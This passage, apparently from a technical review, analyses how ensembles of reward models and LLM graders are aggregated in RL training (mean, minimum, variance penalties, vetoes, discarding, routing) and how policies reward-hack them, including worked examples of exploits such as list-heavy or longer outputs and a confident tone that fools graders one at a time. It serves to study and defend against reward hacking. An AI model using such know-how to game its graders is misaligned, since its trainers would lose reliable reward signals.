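| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 79.7 |

Every rule improved on a single reward model, but the mean did best in five of the six rows. The strict rules were ahead only for summarization with the smallest reward models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest high variance may be a larger problem. The source of diversity mattered about as much as the rule. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble with a finetune ensemble reduced the mean's win rate from 90.0% to 87.3% for summaries and from 81.6% to 80.5% for dialogue.

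The minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation gave similar results, probably because both subtract a similar amount from the mean. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, their lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. If the spread is also the same for every response, the subtraction doesn't change which response wins on average. Both rules can help only to the extent that the spread is larger for the responses that the ensemble overrates.

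These results conflict less with those of Coste and colleagues than they appear to. Choosing from 64 responses gives a KL value of only 3.2, compared with 8.4 for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used, so the smaller search was less likely to turn up responses with badly mistaken scores.

PPO moved the policies much further, and overoptimization did appear. Eisenstein and colleagues report PPO results for every rule except the minimum, which they had found inferior overall. On summaries, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and a KL weight of 0.01, the pretrain ensembles reached evaluator scores of 2.37 with the mean, 2.40 with the deviation penalty and 2.43 with the median, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

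With 220-million-parameter reward models, the KL weight mattered more than the aggregation rule. In the dialogue task, reducing the weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's score from 1.75 to 1.22 under the mean, from 1.70 to 0.64 under the deviation penalty, and from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model. The penalty did not prevent overoptimization here, and at the lower weight the policy trained with it scored worse than the one trained on the mean.

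The evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a prompted language model to compare responses instead, they found more cases where further training made the policy worse.

### Errors that no member flags

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the trained policies' outputs. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training on the pretrain ensemble's mean, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. In a third task, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

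The individual reward models encouraged the same changes, so the ensemble did too. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse training examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move the policy into regions where all the models make the same extrapolation errors. They measured these changes with the mean, but if every member gives a high score, the minimum is also high and the disagreement penalty is small.

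Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit algebraically. Suppose k models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and no model is consistently stricter than another on a given prompt. The error variance of the mean is then σ² divided by the effective number of votes, as in Kohli's study of graders. The spread of the scores follows a different formula:

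expected variance between models = σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

With five models and σ² = 1, if the models' errors are independent, the error variance of their mean is 0.2 and the variance between models is 0.8. If the correlation between errors rises to 0.5, the error variance of the mean triples to 0.6 and the variance between models halves to 0.4. A disagreement penalty would therefore shrink as the mean became less reliable.

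Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error common to all the models. If every model adds one point for a list, the scores are the same as if lists really deserved one more point. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as human checks or an exact test.

They also set a limit on how much true quality best-of-n can lose by selecting by the mean, assuming that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The limit grows with the square root of log n and with the standard deviation of the mean's error. Increasing n from 64 to 12,500 raises it by about 50%, and tripling the error variance raises it by 73%. The actual loss may be smaller, but a larger n allows more damage from the error that remains after averaging.

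### Cheaper ensembles and later tests

Training and running several large reward models takes a lot of computing resources. Zhai and colleagues used less by applying low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices added to it. They trained only 1.25% to 4.53% of the reward model's parameters for their ensembles. Because members that share most of their parameters tend to give scores that are too similar, the researchers added a training term that encourages differences between the small matrices.

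In a summarization task with a gold reward model, the policy still overoptimized when it maximized the mean score of these more diverse reward models. Subtracting a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean eliminated the overoptimization in runs with four seeds. The penalty also lowered the ensemble's score while raising the gold score, which is consistent with it blocking mistaken rewards. Zhai and colleagues caution that the penalty may also discourage good responses that are slightly unusual.

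They also explain why a KL penalty can miss bad responses. Training sometimes samples a poor response that has become less likely than it was under the initial policy. The logarithm of p/p₀ is then negative, so subtracting it raises the reward. A disagreement penalty can still lower the reward if the reward models disagree about the response.

Other work has looked for ensembles that need less compute or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews models that share everything except their output layer, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. It also cites a comparison that found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles that differ only in their output layers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the minimum rule to direct preference optimization.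 It derives a reward from how much each policy in an ensemble has changed a response's probability, then takes the lowest of these rewards.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic. For example, if one reward model scores two responses 8 and 4, and another scores them 4 and 8, each model gives an average of 6. Taking the minimum for each response gives an average of only 4, because it uses the first model's low score for one response and the second model's low score for the other.

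AdvPO looks for the most pessimistic plausible reward model for the policy's responses as a whole. It needs only one trained reward model because it estimates uncertainty from how far a response's internal representation lies from that model's training data. In evaluations that combined GPT-4 with human labelling, AdvPO's summaries beat those from an ensemble with a per-response penalty in 77% of comparisons and lost in 20%. In dialogue, AdvPO won 43.0% and lost 30.5%.

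The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. The ensemble used three 3-billion-parameter models, whereas AdvPO used one with 7 billion. AdvPO also steered the policy toward reference responses, and without them it lost to the full version 74% to 17% on summaries. The full version beat a per-response penalty with the same uncertainty estimate by a smaller margin, 67% to 30%, so the reference responses may explain much of AdvPO's advantage.

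In the same work, the spread of the three smaller reward models on summaries did not rise steadily as their scores moved further from the gold score, and using five models did not fix this. This limits how useful a disagreement penalty can be, because the penalty relies on the spread to indicate error.

### From reward models to verdicts

Each reward model in an ensemble always gives the same response the same score, so taking the minimum adds no random noise. Repeated verdicts from one grader vary randomly, so their minimum can change between rounds of grading. For a response with a pass probability of 0.8, the minimum of five verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.18 for the mean. The experiments on reward models did not include this noise.

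Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. A reward model can give an exploit a low score every time, but a grader called repeatedly may fail the exploit on one call and pass it on the next. If an exploit fools the grader on 60% of calls, its average reward is 0.60 under the mean and 0.08 under the minimum of five verdicts. If the policy improves the exploit so that it works on 95% of calls, its average reward under the minimum rises to 0.77.

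The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. The minimum suppresses exploits that work only some of the time, and it can block a reliable exploit if another grader on the panel consistently rejects it.

The argument for penalizing disagreement weakens even more when the verdicts are repeated pass/fail judgments from one grader. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the spread of scores grew as the policy exploited the mean, but the variance of repeated verdicts can shrink as an exploit becomes established. If the pass probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance of a single verdict falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. The penalty is therefore largest when passing and failing are equally likely, and it almost disappears once the policy can reliably exploit the grader.

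Hahami and colleagues justify their family of strict rules by treating the true reward as uncertain. The spread between reward models roughly estimates that uncertainty, whereas the spread between one grader's repeated verdicts measures that grader's consistency. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses estimates of reward uncertainty from either ensembles or prompted models in policy optimization. Trainers who use a prompted model's estimate should first check that it rises when the grader is wrong.

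Bounded verdicts also reduce the need for protection against extreme scores, because no single verdict can dominate the others. If four reward models with unbounded scores give a response 1 and a fifth gives it 21, the mean is 5 and the minimum is 1. With five pass/fail verdicts, one mistaken pass raises the vote fraction by only 0.2, although GRPO can still magnify that difference within a group.

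Pass/fail verdicts also remove the problem of score offsets that differ between reward models, because a pass is worth 1 from every grader.

The strongest remaining argument for the minimum is that wrongly rewarding a bad response can do more lasting damage than wrongly rejecting a good one, whether the scores come from reward models or prompted graders. But the minimum rejects more good responses when verdicts are noisy. A good response that passes 90% of individual calls passes all five only 59% of the time.

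The KL penalty carries over to grader verdicts more directly than the other methods in these experiments because it doesn't depend on how the scorers disagree. It can slow the policy's movement toward an error that every grader shares, but it also slows real improvement. Its best weight will not carry over, because that depends on the reward's scale and whether the algorithm normalizes rewards. The PPO experiments don't show how strict rules behave when GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation.

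### A one-sided veto

A trainer who already knows what an exploit looks like can test for it directly. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do this for image generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They first trained a model on a combination of human-preference and rubric rewards, then examined 205 of its failures. The model repeatedly added garbled text that nobody had requested and made images look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style.

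Ban and colleagues had a grader check for these faults in a second training run, but only on prompts where they would be undesirable. If the grader finds a fault, the preference reward z changes as follows:

vetoed reward = min(z, 0)

If the detector finds no fault, the preference reward z stays the same. Rewards are normalized so that 0 is the training batch's average. The veto can therefore cancel an above-average preference reward but can't lower one that is already below average, and avoiding the fault adds nothing to the reward. With several detectors, one positive finding is enough to trigger the veto, which makes it similar to the minimum rule.

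Ban and colleagues compared the veto with adding the detector's result as another reward. They tested both versions with two preference reward models, one trained on Arena leaderboard votes and the other a public model called PickScore. The table shows how often a Gemini model preferred the trained model's images to the original model's. Ties presumably count toward the rate.

| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
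|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added as a reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did much better than the additive reward, and a second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked them in the same order. But the veto did not improve the overall win rate over using no detectors. It seems to have changed which prompts the model did well on. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without detectors. Averaging the two models' parameters gave better results than either model, at 66.0% and 62.6%. Each result comes from one training seed and the best of five checkpoints, so small differences are uncertain.

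Ban and colleagues say the veto has an advantage because it gives no reward for avoiding an exploit. That explanation is incomplete, because their algorithm also subtracts the mean reward of each group of images. After this subtraction, giving every clean image a bonus has the same effect as deducting an equal amount from every faulty one. The size of the penalty may matter more. If the additive detector result is normalized like the other rewards and 5% of a batch has the fault, a faulty image ends up 4.6 standard deviations below a clean one. This gap could outweigh most differences in preference, whereas the veto removes at most the image's own preference reward.

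Subtracting the group mean can also leave a faulty image with a positive advantage. In the following example, which includes only the preference reward, image A contains garbled text and the other three images are clean.

| Image | Original reward | Reward after veto | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | 0 | +0.375 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.875 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.125 |

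The veto ranks A below B, but A's reward is still above average, so training would continue to encourage it. The rubric rewards could change this result. To discourage every detected exploit, a trainer would need to apply a further penalty after subtracting the group mean.

The same veto could protect a language model's rubric reward, but the trainer would still have to choose how to combine repeated detector verdicts. Suppose a detector flags a real exploit on 60% of calls and a clean response on 5%. Calling it five times and vetoing on any positive verdict catches 99% of exploits but also vetoes 23% of clean responses. Requiring a majority reduces false vetoes to about 0.1% but catches only 68% of exploits.

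## Averaging, weighting or discarding when different graders disagree

A trainer can treat repeated calls to one grader as interchangeable because they share the same pass probability for a given response. Different models, however, vary in how leniently they grade, how much of the scale they use and how often they are right, so an average that ignores these differences can be worse than one good grader.

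### Leniency, scale and skill

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 models' scores for school essays with human scores on a 0–1,000 scale. On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the humans, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 189 points below them. On a second collection of essays, the models' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas trained human raters differed by at most 1%. A trainer who chooses graders by their correlation with human scores won't notice these differences in leniency, because correlation ignores constant differences.

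GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels any constant difference in an averaged reward. However, an exploratory analysis in *LLM Judges as Raters* found that leniency varied with essay quality, and subtracting a constant can't remove that variation.

Averaging doesn't cancel differences in how graders use the scale either. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on 5,000 prompts and found that scores cluster near the top. Preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones only slightly lower. If a grader with such a narrow range is averaged with one that uses the whole scale, the latter largely determines the average.

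Suppose two graders score four responses from 1 to 10, and their rankings conflict.

| Response | Wide grader | Narrow grader | Mean score | Mean after normalizing each grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | +0.15 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | +0.78 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | −0.78 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | −0.15 |

The mean score ranks the responses as the wide grader does. It has a correlation of 0.98 with the wide grader's scores and −0.20 with the narrow grader's, although the formula gives both graders the same weight. The last column shows the mean after rescaling each grader's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. B now comes first, because the wide grader rates it above average and the narrow grader prefers it to A.

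*GDPO* (2026), a method for training on several rewards at once, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn symbolic music into programs, adopts the method because components with high variance can dominate if the sum comes first. The same step would work for a panel of graders. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) similarly standardizes each grader's scores to check whether differences in generosity affect its results. Its 12 graders had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.61 under a shared rubric.

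Normalizing each grader's scores can magnify one stray point, just as GRPO magnifies one lost vote. It also leaves similar graders with extra influence, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows for correlated rewards. If two of three normalized graders correlate at 0.9 and the third is independent of both, the sum of their scores correlates at 0.87 with each of the similar graders and at 0.46 with the third.

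Normalization also gives a poor grader the same influence as a good one. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested ten graders on one set of summaries, and their rank correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. A fixed jury reached 0.64 on that set, below the best single grader, and 0.68 on a second dataset, where it tied with the best.

Averaging a better grader's scores with a weaker grader's reduces error only if the weaker grader is not too noisy. Suppose two graders respond equally to true quality but make errors with variances of 1 and v. If the errors are independent, the average has an error variance of (1 + v)/4, which is lower than the better grader's only if v is below 3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, v must be below about 1.7. Adding three more graders like the weaker one, with the same correlation between every pair, raises this limit only to about 1.9.

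If human scores are available, a trainer can calibrate the graders instead. *Who Judges the Judge?* uses isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing function from each grader's scores to human scores. This can correct leniency and uneven use of the scale, but not a wrong ranking. The fit may also become outdated as the policy's responses change.

### Five small graders in EvoLM

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of pooling five graders. The method, EvoLM, trains one model, Qwen3-8B, both as a policy that answers questions and as a rubric generator that writes the criteria for judging the answers. A small grader, Qwen3-1.7B, applies the criteria and doesn't change during training. Training alternates between the two roles, with 50 steps for each.

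When the policy trains, the grader's score for an answer is the reward. When the rubric generator trains, it writes several candidate rubrics for a question, and the grader applies each one to two answers. The default pair consists of an answer from the current policy, which Li and colleagues assume is better, and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. A good rubric should lead the grader to prefer the newer answer, so the reward is:

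rubric reward = 0.7 × margin + 0.3 × format

The margin is the newer answer's score minus the older one's, and the format term is 1 if the rubric has the required structure.

For the comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the single grader with a panel. It contained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and three models of about a billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. One type of pooled reward (Equation 9 in the paper) is:

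rubric reward = w₁ × average margin + w₂ × format + w₃ × agreement

The weights were either 0.7, 0.3 and 0, or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Another reward (Equation 10) uses only the votes, where each grader votes for the answer it scores higher:

rubric reward = share of votes for the newer answer − (1 − agreement)

Agreement is Fleiss's kappa, a measure of how much more often graders agree than chance would predict, restricted to values from 0 to 1.

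The table shows the policy's average score across 12 benchmarks and Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in picking the better response on RewardBench 2 using the resulting rubrics.

| Reward for the rubric generator | Policy average | Rubric accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| Average of five scores | 67.3 | 37.9 |
| Majority of five votes | 66.2 | 42.7 |
| Votes with a penalty for disagreement | 67.7 | 45.7 |
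| Average margin and format | 66.4 | 46.2 |
| Average margin, format and agreement | 66.2 | 45.1 |

The single grader produced the best policy, but both equations reward rubrics, not answers. The pooled reward therefore trains the rubric generator and affects the policy indirectly, through the rubrics and through shared parameters. The panel may also have scored the policy's answers in these runs, but Li and colleagues give no formula for that step. The results are weak evidence about using a panel's verdict to reward the policy directly.

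The results are also uncertain because Li and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor uncertainty intervals for this comparison. Changing only the size of a single grader moved the policy's average score between 66.5 and 69.3, a wider range than across the five pooled rewards. The policy trained with the disagreement penalty averaged below the single-grader policy entirely because of two benchmarks. It scored 77.1 instead of 86.2 on HumanEval+, a programming test, and 55.9 instead of 67.6 on BBH, a reasoning test. Across the other ten benchmarks, it was slightly ahead.

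Li and colleagues suggest that the graders' different calibrations diluted the signal, and that averaging their scores destroyed the ranking of responses. But the average margin has the same calibration problem, because the difference between two average scores equals the average of the differences. Yet the reward that combined average margin with format produced the most accurate rubrics. Adding the format term raised rubric accuracy by almost the same amount with one grader (from 37.2 to 46.0) as with five (from 37.9 to 46.2). If the plain average had no format term, badly structured rubrics could explain its low accuracy.

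The disagreement penalty in Equation 10 also produces odd rewards if a program calculates Fleiss's kappa from the five votes on a single pair. Every split vote then has a kappa of −0.25, which the restriction raises to 0. A unanimous vote makes the formula divide zero by zero, so the program has to assign kappa a value. If it treats unanimity as full agreement, a rubric that leads all five graders to the wrong answer gets a reward of 0, while one that leads four of them to the right answer gets −0.2. If it sets the undefined kappa to 0, the reward is always the vote fraction minus 1, which GRPO treats exactly like the vote fraction. The score of 67.7 is therefore little evidence about disagreement penalties in general.

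The panel did have an advantage when other graders applied the finished rubrics. With OLMo-3-7B, rubrics trained on votes and agreement scored 46.2 on JudgeBench, another test of choosing between responses, versus 40.2 for rubrics trained with one grader. But rubrics trained on average margin, format and agreement scored only 31.1, so training with a panel doesn't guarantee that rubrics will transfer to other graders.

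### Confidence weighting and discarding in RaRE

Liu and colleagues used pooled verdicts directly as the policy's reward. Their three-step method, Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE), combines two graders that read the whole rubric and rate the response from 1 to 5.

RaRE first reads the probabilities that a grader assigns to the five possible ratings. If p(k) is the probability of rating k, the expected rating and variance are:

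E = Σ k p(k)

V = Σ (k − E)² p(k)

It then weights each grader by its confidence, c = 1/(1 + V), and divides the weighted average by 5 to obtain the reward:

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / 5(c₁ + c₂)

Suppose one grader puts 90% of its probability on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5, while another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The first grader has an expected rating of 4.1, a variance of 0.09 and a weight of 0.92. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is 3.90, compared with 3.55 without the weights, and the reward is 0.78.

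In the last step, RaRE discards disputed responses. It divides the gap between the two ratings by the length of the scale, which is 4 for ratings from 1 to 5, and treats the response as disputed if the result exceeds a threshold, τ. At τ = 0.30, a response is disputed when its ratings are more than 1.2 points apart. RaRE replaces the disputed response's reward with the mean reward of the undisputed responses in its group. The group mean then equals that value, so the disputed response has an advantage of zero.

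Discarding can catch errors that confidence weighting misses. In one example, the question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the response to say that doctors should not override her, but the response said that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it an expected rating of 4.99, and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. An expected rating so close to 5 means almost no variance, so confidence weighting gives GPT-4o-mini nearly full weight. The combined rating would be at least 3.47, but the two ratings differ by 3.03, which is enough for RaRE to discard the response.

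### What RaRE achieved on HealthBench

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions using GRPO with groups of eight responses. They used two pairs of graders because Gemini doesn't provide the probabilities required for the weighting. The table gives HealthBench scores with 95% intervals. The untrained model scored 0.257.

| Grader or pair | Rule | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
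| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | single | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | single | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini | single | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | mean | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | mean, discarding | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighting | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighting, discarding | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 |

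The plain mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's verdicts produced a policy closer to the weaker grader's than to the stronger one's. Discarding about 5% of responses raised the policy's score from 0.307 to 0.347. Confidence weighting alone did no better than either of its graders, but combining it with discarding produced the best policy. Both seem necessary for that pair. With whole-number ratings and no weighting, discarding scored only 0.295.

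Liu and colleagues describe discarding as the more important of the two mechanisms, but discarding alone brought little benefit in another experiment. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and DeepSeek's ratings were used only to identify disputed responses to discard. The score was 0.342, compared with 0.339 for GPT-4o-mini without discarding.

The intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs, which may be large. In a test of different thresholds on 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without discarding, 0.251 at τ = 0.15, 0.301 at 0.25, 0.330 at 0.30 and 0.273 at 0.35. These graders gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so under the published formula, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 both discard only the responses whose ratings differ by at least three points. If the code follows the formula, the difference between 0.301 and 0.330 is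 variation between runs, and it is larger than the gain from discarding, 0.314 to 0.330.

Small changes to the weighting also had suspiciously large effects. Using the probability of the most likely rating as a grader's weight reduced the score on those 1,000 prompts from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. Relying only on the more confident grader reduced it to 0.198. RaRE had already discarded every response with a gap of more than 1.2 points, so changing the weights could not move the combined rating by a full point. Unstable training may be as good an explanation for these results as the weighting formula.

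GPT-4o-mini was one of the two graders used to train the winning policy, and it also graded the HealthBench responses for the headline result. To test whether this overlap affected the result, Liu and colleagues regraded the saved responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family.

| Grader or pair used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting and discarding | 0.364 | 0.355 |
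| DeepSeek | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean and discarding | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |

The best configuration still ranks first, about 0.023 ahead of the best single grader. But the other discarding policy falls below the one trained with DeepSeek alone, so its advantage depended on which grader scored the test. Liu and colleagues also chose their pairs after seeing which HealthBench themes each grader helped with, which may favour RaRE on that benchmark.

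### Results on science questions

Liu and colleagues trained policies on science questions and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that can be graded without a model. Averaged over five training runs, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406, a difference they report is not statistically significant. Weighting without discarding scored 0.372, below the 0.400 of GPT-4o-mini alone.

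Another evaluation tested one trained policy of each kind with the answer choices in ten different orders. RaRE averaged 39.3% (95% interval 37.6 to 41.1), GPT-4o-mini alone 38.4% (37.3 to 39.5), DeepSeek alone 38.0% (36.7 to 39.3) and the untrained model 37.0% (36.0 to 37.9). The intervals for the trained policies overlap considerably, so neither evaluation shows that RaRE beats a good single grader at science.

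The best threshold also differed. On a validation set of science questions, it was τ = 0.40, which discarded about 24% of responses, compared with 5% for the best setting in the medical test with Gemini and DeepSeek. A trainer would therefore need a trusted set of questions to tune the threshold for each task and pair of graders.

### What a large gap between graders means

Two graders can rate a response differently because its quality is in doubt or because they apply different standards. In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE discarded 25% of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the discarded responses.

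When one grader is usually more lenient, the threshold tolerates larger errors from it in the harsh direction than in the generous one. Suppose its ratings average one point higher than the other grader's and the threshold is 1.2 points. RaRE then discards a response if the lenient grader is just over 0.2 points more generous than usual, but keeps it if that grader is two points harsher than usual. Subtracting each grader's average rating before measuring the gap would remove this asymmetry.

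### Discarding compared with penalizing

A discarded response contributes nothing to the update, whereas a disagreement penalty can make the policy less likely to produce similar responses. The table shows the advantages for four responses that two graders rated from 1 to 5. The graders disagree only about response B.

| Response | Ratings | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Minimum | Discarding |
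|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 4 | +0.99 | +1.29 | +1.34 | +1.23 |
| B | 5 and 2 | +0.55 | −0.20 | −0.45 | 0 |
| C | 3 and 3 | +0.11 | +0.37 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| D | 1 and 1 | −1.65 | −1.47 | −1.34 | −1.54 |

If the rating of 5 is a mistake, the penalty and the minimum train the policy to avoid a bad response, while discarding only stops the policy from learning to repeat it. If the rating of 2 is the mistake, the penalty and the minimum train the policy to avoid a good response, while discarding only loses the chance to learn from it. Discarding is therefore more cautious when the trainer doesn't know which grader to believe, and penalizing is better when the stricter grader is usually right. Penalties helped in reward-model ensembles in cases where a high score from only some of the models was often an error.

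Discarding has a safety drawback, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If only one grader notices a dangerous piece of advice, the rule may remove the response, and the policy then gets no signal to avoid that advice.

Discarding can also give the remaining responses more influence. The substituted rewards add nothing to the squared deviations from the group mean, but the algorithm still counts them when it averages those deviations to calculate the standard deviation. If n of G responses remain, dividing by that standard deviation makes their advantages √(G/n) times as large as they would be in a group without the discarded responses. When two of eight remain and their rewards differ, their advantages are +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1. A trainer could skip groups with only a few undisputed responses left.

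### Why EvoLM and RaRE can both be right

Neither EvoLM nor RaRE found that a plain average of graders beat the best single grader. EvoLM's average scored 67.3, compared with 69.3 for one grader, and RaRE's plain mean scored 0.307, compared with 0.338 for DeepSeek alone. The results are consistent even though EvoLM's best policy came from one grader and RaRE's from two, because RaRE's best policy didn't use the plain mean.

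RaRE improved on this by discarding disputed responses. EvoLM's pooled rewards discarded none and scored every rubric using all five graders, including the weakest. RaRE also used two much larger graders that seemed to have complementary strengths, while three of EvoLM's five had only about a billion parameters. If those three made far more errors than the single grader, the earlier calculation suggests that averaging all five equally would be worse than using the single grader.

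The rewards also trained different models for different tasks. A panel might help judge medical answers without helping decide whether a rubric separates a newer answer from an older one. A fair comparison of the aggregation rules would require the same policy, graders and questions for every rule, with several training runs each.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger grader

A trainer can get a better verdict on an uncertain case instead of discarding it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a grader that uses more compute and reasons before it answers.

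One method uses a reward model that compares two responses and estimates the difference in reward between them. That is enough for RLOO, because a response's advantage is the average difference between its reward and those of the other responses in the group. The reward model also estimates its uncertainty from how far its internal representation of the pair lies from its training data. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which response is better or declares a tie.

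This measure distinguishes unfamiliar pairs from evenly matched ones. A stronger grader may judge an unfamiliar pair more accurately, but it can't find a clear winner when two responses are equally good.

On RM-Bench, a difficult test for reward models, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 44% of pairs. Accuracy was 77.1% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and 88.1% when it judged every pair. The table shows the results when Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with these rewards.

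| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Most uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Choosing uncertain pairs did better than choosing at random in five of these six comparisons. The improvements over the reward model alone were small, at most 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, and the scores have no error bars. The trained policies improved much less than the reward's accuracy did.

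Routing also brings back the problem of unequal scales. Xu and colleagues convert a clear verdict from DeepSeek-R1 into a probability close to 0 or 1, then take the log-odds to get a reward difference. A probability of 0.99 gives a difference of 4.6, whereas a probability of 0.8 from a reward model gives only 1.4. The stronger grader's verdict therefore counts more than three times as much, and the ratio depends on the probability the trainer chooses for a clear verdict.

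A trainer could call a third grader only when two cheap graders disagree. In RaRE's cost comparison, grading the 6,400 responses in one training run cost $4.46 with the two cheap graders and $18.42 with GPT-4o alone, so sending 5% of responses to GPT-4o would add about $0.92 and sending 25% would add about $4.60. But a more expensive grader isn't always better. The policy trained with GPT-4o alone scored 0.335 on HealthBench, slightly below the one trained with GPT-4o-mini. Calling a third grader only on disagreement also can't correct a mistake that both cheap graders make.

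## Which exploits each rule pays for, and errors that graders share

A response that fools every grader gets the full reward under every aggregation rule. Many exploits fool only some of the graders at first, and the rule then determines how much reward they get.

### An exploit that spreads through a panel

Suppose five different graders check whether an answer to the warfarin question includes the warning about bleeding, and each grader always gives the same response the same verdict. The table shows the rewards for three bad responses, which leave out the warning but which some or all of the graders accept, and for a good response that one harsh grader rejects.

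| Response | Passes out of five | Mean | Hard majority | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, fools one grader | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Bad, fools three graders | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Bad, fools all five graders | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good, one harsh grader rejects it | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |

Under the mean of five graders, each additional grader that the policy fools adds 0.2 to the reward. The policy can therefore build an exploit gradually, for example by adopting a confident tone that works on one grader and later adding a list of references that works on another. GRPO increases the incentive for the first step. If one response in a group of eight fools one grader and the other seven fool none, the first response's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had fooled all five.

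A better response in the group reduces that advantage. If one of the other seven responses includes the warning and passes all five graders, its advantage is +2.59 and the exploit's is only +0.15. Averaging the verdicts is therefore most likely to start reinforcing an exploit on prompts where the policy rarely meets the criterion properly.

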